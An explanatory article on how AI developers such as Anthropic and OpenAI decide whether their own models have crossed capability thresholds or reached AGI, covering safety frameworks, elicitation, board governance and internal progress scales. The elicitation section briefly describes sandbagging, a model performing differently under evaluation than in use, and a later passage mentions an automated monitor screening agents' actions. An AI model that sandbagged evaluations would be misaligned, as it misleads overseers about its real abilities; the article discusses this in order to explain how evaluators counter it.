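# How AI developers certify the capability levels of their own systems

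## What a developer decides when it certifies its own system

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

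In self-certification, a developer formally decides whether its own system has reached a stated level of capability. This decision is also called a determination, and a positive determination that the company publishes is called a designation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all make determinations. The developer making the determination has usually also built the system, tested it and defined the level, and it often hopes to sell the system.

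### Three kinds of verdict

The most famous conclusion a developer could reach is that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Declaring AGI has mattered in practice because of contract terms. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest early investor, made some of Microsoft's commercial rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

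When a company finds that its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, its own published policy requires it to put safeguards in place. These are measures against misuse or theft of the model, or unauthorised action by it, such as refusals, monitoring and security controls. OpenAI made such a finding in September 2026, when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

Companies also rate their systems on internal scales of progress towards AGI. The rating may guide planning, and it gives the company something to announce, but usually no contract clause or safeguard depends on it.

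The same ability can count toward more than one verdict. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Reaching that threshold requires OpenAI to tighten the security around the model, whereas a progress scale would record the same ability as a milestone. Readers of a company announcement therefore have to work out which verdict the company is giving. The framework has no progress scale or procedure for declaring AGI, which it mentions only as part of the company's mission. OpenAI and Anthropic have published something close to a full procedure, from first test to final decision, only for dangerous-capability thresholds.

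### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

That procedure is part of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it says it will apply. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, drawing on an idea from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic (2026) later described the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level, the company should bring in stricter safeguards. This form suited language models in 2023, which were little more than chat interfaces and whose dangers were mostly still to come. A company could promise protections against a model that helps people build weapons without claiming that such a model existed.

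Developers took on the judging themselves largely because no regulator in 2023 had the task of deciding when a model had become dangerous, while the developers had the models, the test results and the engineers. Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy its policy and that lawmakers would borrow from it. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its first framework, which it presented partly as a way to meet voluntary safety commitments from that July (OpenAI 2023). Google DeepMind published its own in 2024. By the count in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, 11 companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's, and the frameworks have influenced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

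Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that third parties should ideally govern all the leading developers. These third parties, rather than the developers, would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which the existing safeguards no longer suffice and the company must move to a stronger set. Anthropic calls these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was then the default, and ASL-3 was the stricter set above it. One threshold, CBRN-3, describes a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's test is what such people could achieve with full access to the model, given funding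 and up to a year, that they could not achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

OpenAI has a similar threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but its baseline is the tools available in 2021. It sorts its thresholds into two grades, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. All of these definitions concern what people could do with a model, or what a model could do by itself, in the world, rather than how it scores on a test.

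### From threshold to published verdict

Anthropic made the Opus 4.6 decision under version 2.2 of its policy, which applied until late February 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has different names for the steps but follows much the same order.

A developer writes the capability thresholds for its own systems. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of leaders from across the company, approves the threat models behind the thresholds. A threat model describes who might cause which harm and by what route. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. A threshold's wording can determine whether a model crosses it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that a threshold based on a doubling of the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole,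 because readers could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity does not always double progress, so a model might cross the threshold on one reading but not the other.

A team then tests the model. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that only its own staff will use, if they are a large enough advance. Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency) or after six months of accumulated improvements. The testers' findings go into a report. To keep a model under the existing safeguards, Anthropic's testers had to argue that it was far enough below the threshold.

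At OpenAI, the SAG reads the report, determines whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can call for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the determination together. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Version 2.2 did not require either body to vote.

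The titles of these bodies are a poor guide to their power. An advisory group such as the SAG can only recommend. Anthropic's officer could decide only jointly with the chief executive. Presumably either could withhold agreement, but the policy had no rule for resolving a disagreement. A board can overrule an executive if it chooses to review the decision, and a board committee does much of that review. Appointments are another source of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had no vote on Opus 4.6 but can appoint members of Anthropic's board, and the SAG's members get their one-year terms from the leadership they advise.

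The last step is a public summary. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasoning. Anthropic committed to publishing summaries of its reports. Both may leave out sensitive details. Outsiders therefore see a summary written by the company that made the decision.

### Elicitation, and why scores rarely settle the matter

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Elicitation is their effort to draw out its full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For example, if a model solves a task in one of ten tries on average, a tester who runs the task once will probably record a failure. But an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts and can tell a good answer from a bad one will probably succeed,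 because the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Both companies therefore try to test as a determined attacker would. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, the best scaffolds it can find (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps), and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal the model or persuade it to ignore its restrictions, so its policy called for testing versions without safety training. Their tests have sometimes fallen short of this standard. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or having the model write out its reasoning, though it thought it unlikely that the results substantially underestimated the model's capabilities.

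A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure, even after careful elicitation, may mean only that nobody has found the right method yet. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may also sandbag, which means it performs differently under evaluation than in real use. In that case, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, to work from a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

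The tests also measure the capability described in the threshold only indirectly. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for instance, cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory processes, which is quite different from a novice producing a weapon. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a score above one means only that the model may have reached the real threshold. OpenAI then judges whether it has, based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

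In biology, test scores can leave the level of risk unresolved. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

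In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an argued case instead, reasoning that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms. By 2026 it was saying that it could not give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold. The reasoning is sound, since tests in this field quickly become outdated. But outsiders cannot check the verdict by comparing a score with a pass mark, and the verdict depends more on the judgement of the people involved.

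A developer that relies on judgement also needs a rule for cases that judgement cannot settle. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it put ASL-3 safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4.

### Capability, safeguards and release

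Certification involves three separate questions: whether a model has reached a capability level, whether its safeguards are good enough, and whether the company may release it. These questions are easy to merge, and companies have done so. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on a model before and after adding protections, and to release it only if the second score was "medium" or lower. The same scale therefore measured both the model's ability and the strength of its protections. OpenAI abandoned this method in 2025, calling it flawed, and began to assess each safeguard on its own evidence. Anthropic at first used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, then narrowed the term to safeguards in 2024.

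Each question now has its own report. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Capabilities Report, which covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how well they work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the leadership on release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the same two reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on each.

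Crossing a threshold therefore does not prohibit release. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed one, provided that the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model requires safeguards earlier, during development. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would meet the Critical standard, and its guideline was to halt further development until it had.

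A developer can also begin work on safeguards before it determines a model's capability level. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards and expand testing.

Two models with identical test results could need different safeguards before release, depending on what competitors have released. When the SAG judges whether protections suffice, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic kept a similar option in a footnote.

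Before releasing a system, a developer must also decide whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, which capability tests alone cannot settle. At OpenAI, the chief executive is formally responsible for accepting this risk. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks.

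## OpenAI's board and the power to declare AGI

OpenAI's published procedure for declaring AGI used to be little more than one sentence: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." "The board" meant the board of the nonprofit that controls the company.

### Where the power is written

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but does not specify who decides when such systems exist. One of the Charter's promises depends on a similar judgement. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI named nobody to estimate that chance and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

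In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money, with the nonprofit's board in control and a duty to advance the Charter's aims. The board therefore had general authority over the company, but the sentence about determining AGI comes from a web page on OpenAI's structure, which the company published in June 2023, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI repeated the Charter's definition right after that sentence, as the passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* shows, so it is easy to assume that both came from the Charter.

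The board had six members when VentureBeat drew attention to the page in November 2023. Three were executives of the company whose technology they would be judging: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a director at a Georgetown University centre for security and technology. Two legal experts told VentureBeat that the arrangement was unusual. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle, since a company may reserve particular questions for its board. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, pointed to two safeguards: the board owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors, and most directors held no equity.

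A declaration would have been costly for Microsoft. Its licences covered only "pre-AGI" technology, so any system the board declared to be AGI would have fallen outside them and the other commercial terms. Some accounts, such as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, go further and describe Microsoft's existing licences as ending once the board announced AGI. OpenAI's narrower published wording excluded the AGI system and seems to have let Microsoft keep its rights to earlier models, though these would presumably have lost much of their value once a far better system existed.

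OpenAI published no test for AGI, no procedure or deadline for the board's decision, and no requirement that the board consider whether a system was AGI. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a new frontier model triggers an evaluation that ends in a decision, but the board could leave AGI undeclared by never discussing it.

### What the definition leaves open

Without a test, the directors had only the definition to go on, and each part of it allows more than one reading.

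"Highly autonomous" is a matter of degree. A system might work for a whole day without help but still need a person to choose the task, supply missing background and check the result. OpenAI did not say how much of this help a system could need and still count as highly autonomous.

"Outperforms humans" doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average worker, a trained professional or the best specialist alive, or whether it concerns quality, speed or cost. If a system drafts contracts slightly worse than a lawyer does but at a hundredth of the price, the board could argue that it outperforms the lawyer or that it doesn't.

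"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. "Most" could mean a majority of tasks, jobs or wages, and "work" may or may not include physical labour. When machines take over a task cheaply, its price also tends to fall, so a successful system could shrink its own tasks' share of the economy. Directors might then reach a different verdict depending on whether they used current wages or the wages paid before the system arrived.

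Whether a system passes can depend on the reading. Suppose that an economy consists of 100 tasks and that a system outperforms people at 60 of them, which together account for 45% of all wages. The system passes if every task counts equally, but not if tasks are weighted by wages. The 40 tasks that people still do better are better paid, averaging about 1.4% of total wages each, against 0.75% for the other 60.

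Now suppose that 20 of those 40 tasks are physical and carry 15% of wages, and that a person has to supervise the system closely in 15 of its 60 successes. Two more readings then become available:

| Reading of the definition (invented example) | Result | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all tasks | 60 of 100 | Yes |
| Majority of all wages | 45% | No |
| Majority of wages, leaving out physical work | 45 of the remaining 85 points, or 53% | Yes |
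| Majority of all tasks, counting only unsupervised successes | 45 of 100 | No |

The system is the same in every row. A board voting on whether it is AGI would be choosing how to interpret the term as well as judging the evidence, and better testing would not remove that choice.

The definition also differs slightly between versions. The Charter refers to "systems", while the 2023 page refers to "a highly autonomous system". OpenAI and Microsoft's 2019 contract also uses the singular, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The plural wording arguably allows a collection of specialised systems to qualify together, while the singular requires one system to meet the definition by itself.

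OpenAI has also used looser definitions. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Neither definition mentions autonomy or economic value.

The private contract may have contained another standard. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the agreement reportedly treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. If the report is right, the board had a public standard based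 on work and a private one based on profit, and a system could meet either without the other. The profit figure would have left the directors less room for interpretation, although they would still have needed to forecast what a system could earn.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later he returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

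The directors did not give AGI as a reason for the dismissal, but the episode still tested their independence because they had to defend a decision that Microsoft opposed. Three months after the dismissal, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was by his own account its largest early donor, described the pressure on them in a lawsuit. His *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleged that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion and supplied the cloud computing that OpenAI needed to operate. Microsoft also told OpenAI's staff that they could move to a new Microsoft laboratory at the same salary. According to the complaint, a lawyer for OpenAI warned Toner that the directors could face claims from investors if the company failed, even though the nonprofit's board did not owe investors a duty to prevent that.

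This account comes from one party, Musk, who had a competing AI company. He also alleged that a breakthrough towards AGI had contributed to the dismissal, but offered little evidence beyond press reports of a secret project called Q*. Even without his account, it is clear that the board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive but could not sustain that decision for a week. A declaration of AGI would have taken rights away from Microsoft directly, so the directors could have expected at least as much resistance.

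Microsoft then gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024 under scrutiny from competition authorities, according to a later complaint by Musk that HackerNoon republished.

### Musk's claim that the new board could not judge

In his 2024 complaint, Musk claimed that after the crisis Altman had picked new directors with Microsoft's blessing, and that they were "ill equipped by design" to decide independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He predicted that they would keep putting off the decision because the delay would let Microsoft keep its licence.

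The claim is about both expertise and independence, and the case for each is different. Musk contrasted the expertise of Toner and McCauley, who had both worked on AI policy, with that of newcomers such as Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, an economist who Musk believed had no experience of AI companies. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on "economically valuable work", and an economist is at least as well placed as an AI policy researcher to say how to measure that. The new board more clearly lacked somebody who could judge the technology itself, since Sutskever and Brockman were no longer on it.

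His point about independence is stronger. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer claimed that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had testified that he personally vetted and approved the new directors, California Insider reported. The lawyer was summarizing the testimony on his client's behalf, but if his account is accurate, Microsoft helped choose the directors who could declare AGI, even though it had the most to lose from a declaration.

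Musk's prediction of endless delay depends on the directors putting Microsoft's interests first. A board loyal to OpenAI would have been tempted to declare AGI too early. Fortune (2024) observed that reaching AGI would work to OpenAI's advantage, because new systems would no longer fall under Microsoft's commercial terms.

Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence. His evidence included the model's scores on a bar exam, a graduate admissions test and a sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but "still incomplete" version of an AGI system. This evidence does not show that GPT-4 met the Charter's definition. Exams are not paid work, GPT-4 did little without a person prompting it, and the researchers had called it incomplete. The request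 also fits badly with Musk's own argument that recognising AGI takes AI expertise, since a San Francisco judge was not obviously better qualified than the board.

OpenAI called the suit "incoherent" and "frivolous" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk*). The dispute moved to a federal court, where Musk repeated his claim about the board's competence. The case ended on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had missed the three-year filing deadline, and it did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

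### An outside panel, and then no trigger

By the time of the trial, OpenAI and Microsoft had changed the arrangement twice. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. The board's declaration had previously been enough, but the panel now had to agree before a declaration could end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. A declaration also mattered less than before, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whether or not those models counted as AGI.

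Under the published terms, the panel could only respond to a declaration, not make one. This protected Microsoft against an early or self-serving declaration by OpenAI, but it did not address the danger raised in Musk's complaint that the board would never declare AGI.

The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it similarly unclear which definition of AGI the panel would apply. It could have been the Charter's wording, the reported profit figure or something else. The announcement also did not explain how long the panel had to decide or what would happen if it disagreed with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that such an opaque agreement, with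 so much money at stake, made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. An outside panel would probably have been more independent than the board, but it would have had to choose between the same definitions with no more public guidance than the directors had.

The panel's role was short-lived. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April, they amended the agreement again. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

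Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is dead, though he adds "as far as I can tell". A news report from the same week, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, calls the phrase an apparent reference to the clause. Their reading is reasonable, because neither the payments nor the licence for models and products now depends on anyone's finding about AGI. Under the October agreement, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods was to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft's published list of new terms mentions neither those methods nor the panel, so it is unclear whether that provision still applies.

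### What the board can still declare

OpenAI has also removed the sentence that first gave the board this power. The current version of *Our structure* describes the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and its control over the for-profit company, but no longer says who decides whether AGI has been reached. The October 2025 announcement referred only to a declaration "by OpenAI". The board could presumably still make one, since the Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time.

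Of the six directors on the board in 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo remain among the current eleven. Musk's criticism of the board's expertise now has less force, because the directors include Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs the board's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. But when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it planned for every Foundation director except Kolter to sit on the for-profit's board too, with a second director leaving that board within a year. Most of the people who could declare AGI on behalf of the nonprofit would therefore not be independent of the business, because they would also direct the company that sells the system.

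If the board declared AGI, the known effects would be mostly symbolic. The announcement would draw enormous attention and put pressure on OpenAI to show how it was keeping the Charter's promise to use AGI for the benefit of all. It would not stop the payments to Microsoft or cancel its licence for models and products. Nor would it by itself require any new safeguards, because OpenAI ties those to its dangerous-capability thresholds. The directors also have a more practical power that does not depend on declaring AGI, since the Foundation can halt a model's release on safety grounds, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitored the restructuring.

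As of October 2026, there is no public record of OpenAI's board declaring AGI. The company's contracts with Microsoft also suggest that the board has not, since Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until the companies negotiated them away, and in October 2025 they were still writing terms for a future declaration. It is unknown whether the directors ever formally considered the question and concluded that AGI had not been reached, because OpenAI never committed to publishing such a conclusion.

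OpenAI's leaders have put less weight on the term "AGI". In August 2025 Altman called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that the principles he published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the Charter did. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have instead set a target of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and plan to define what that means when the time comes.

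## Internal scales that track progress towards AGI

OpenAI's March 2028 target is a milestone on the company's own roadmap, which is not based on a contract or safety framework. An earlier OpenAI roadmap, from July 2024, sorted AI systems into five levels leading towards AGI.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented the levels to its staff on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later, citing a company spokesperson. OpenAI also planned to share the scale with investors and others outside the company, according to a summary of Bloomberg's story by the business news site PYMNTS. Press accounts word the levels differently. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, while PYMNTS and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog describe some levels more fully.

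| Level | Short definition (Axios) | Fuller description (PYMNTS, ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Has conversational language | Can converse with people |
| 2. Reasoners | Solves problems at a human level | Matches a person with a doctorate on basic tasks, without using any tools |
| 3. Agents | Can take actions | Can act for a user over several days |
| 4. Innovators | Can aid in invention | Can itself come up with innovations |
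| 5. Organisations | Can do the work of an organisation | Can do the work of an entire organisation |

The wording of a level affects which systems qualify. Software that books a flight on request is an agent under the short definition because it takes an action, but under the fuller one it would have to keep working for the user for days. Similarly, a model that suggests promising compounds to a chemist would qualify if a level requires only aiding invention, but not if it requires the model to invent something itself.

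OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 in July 2024 and believed it was close to Level 2. ForkLog reports that OpenAI's leaders also demonstrated new GPT-4 skills, which ForkLog describes as reaching the level of human thinking. A demonstration is weak evidence for a level defined by doctoral ability, because the people giving it usually choose the problems. The definitions in the table also include no pass mark and don't specify who decides that a system has moved up. ForkLog adds that OpenAI might adjust the levels over time.

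It was also unclear how the scale related to AGI. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was on it. Axios called all five steps levels of AGI, whereas PYMNTS described them as a way to track progress towards it. The Charter's definition of AGI doesn't correspond neatly to any level. A Level 3 agent might meet it by doing several days' work at a time across most of the economy, while a Level 4 innovator that worked only in chemistry would not.

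### The automated research intern

OpenAI's later goals were narrower and had dates. In October 2025, Altman set the March 2028 target and predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the intern-level goal "according to our measurements".

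OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal part of its agents' output.

Most of the published measurements concern how heavily researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than humans had worked.

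These figures measure activity, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them on a useful result. eWeek similarly notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but acknowledged that its computing power had also grown significantly.

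Some of the more persuasive evidence comes from attendance at the office hours that several OpenAI teams used to hold to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This suggests that agents are good at fixing infrastructure problems, though that is far less demanding than completing a research task that takes days.

OpenAI came closest to testing its own definition when it measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, left out uncertain ones, and grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

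That finding covers tasks of four to eight hours, which is at most one working day, whereas the definition refers to a few days. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably needed help at least as often on longer tasks. The figure also excludes failed tasks. If agents had succeeded at 60% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks (an invented number), they would have completed fewer than 30% of them without help.

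None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because an intern by definition works under direction. But the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on interventions, so it is hard to say what results would have led OpenAI to announce that it had missed its target.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates the percentage of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models perform. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. The share was 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, so nearly all of the rise took place within five months.

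The meaning of "led" comes from an automation scale by Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI leads and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution itself. Anthropic placed more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none of it at AL5.

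The underlying research is a list of more than sixty AI research tasks that Epoch AI drew from existing literature and brainstorming. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it, and called the result its "best first attempt". OpenAI used the same list in its September post, but to sort its agents' output by type of work, such as designing experiments or writing code, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. OpenAI's intern seems to fall between AL3 and AL4, but OpenAI did not rate it that way.

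To produce the ratings, Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Relying on records also makes it easy to miss work that leaves little written trace.

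Rating errors would matter most at the boundary between AL3 and AL4. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then 64% is at AL3. Whether a person gave "close direction" or only "supervised" is often a matter of opinion. If the raters mistook a tenth of the AL3 work for AL4 and made no other errors, the true share led by Claude would be about 19%, because 19% plus a tenth of the 71% that was really at AL3 is roughly 26%.

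Such an error would not easily explain the rise, however. A rater that gave ratings that were too high in August should have done the same in February, yet the February figure was close to zero. The trend is more reliable than the level, provided that Anthropic used the same rating method for both months and its staff did not change how they write up their work.

### What follows from a progress claim

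Neither result required its developer to do anything. Anthropic attached no safeguard to any value of the index, so none is triggered if Claude's share reaches 30% or 50%. OpenAI's intern announcement credited the finding to "our measurements", not to an officer who had to sign it. Neither company gave a committee the job of reviewing its claim or the power to withdraw it. Under a safety framework, by contrast, a report goes to named decision-makers, the verdict can require the company to add protections, and OpenAI's board can reverse that company's verdict.

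OpenAI's post includes an example of the difference. On 7 August, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Reaching the intern goal, which OpenAI announced in the same post, did not lead to any restrictions.

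A single development can still be relevant to both kinds of claim. OpenAI sets its High threshold for self-improvement at the level of a mid-career research engineer. An intern is presumably some way below that, but OpenAI's announcement did not explain how far. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, according to a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index can't show whether she is right because it measures who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast AI advances.

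### Early information that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the best reason to publish such measurements. Public benchmarks show what AI systems can do but not how much they speed up the development of their successors, and most of the evidence on that is inside the companies. The public also learns little from a safety threshold until a model crosses it, whereas a percentage can show progress long before then.

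Anthropic's index partly fulfils that promise. A rise from under 1% to 26% is much more informative than a statement that no model has yet fully automated research. But Anthropic released both figures in September, so the public learned of the change only after it had happened. The company plans to publish the measures regularly, which would make later changes visible sooner. It also released figures on oversight and safety spending. In August, for example, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect, blocking about one decision in 47,000.

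OpenAI's post was useful because it included results that a pure advertisement would have left out, such as the intervention figure. The company supports legally requiring developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Willison (2026) joked that this idea looked like OpenAI's "new AGI". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, the same weekend, Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

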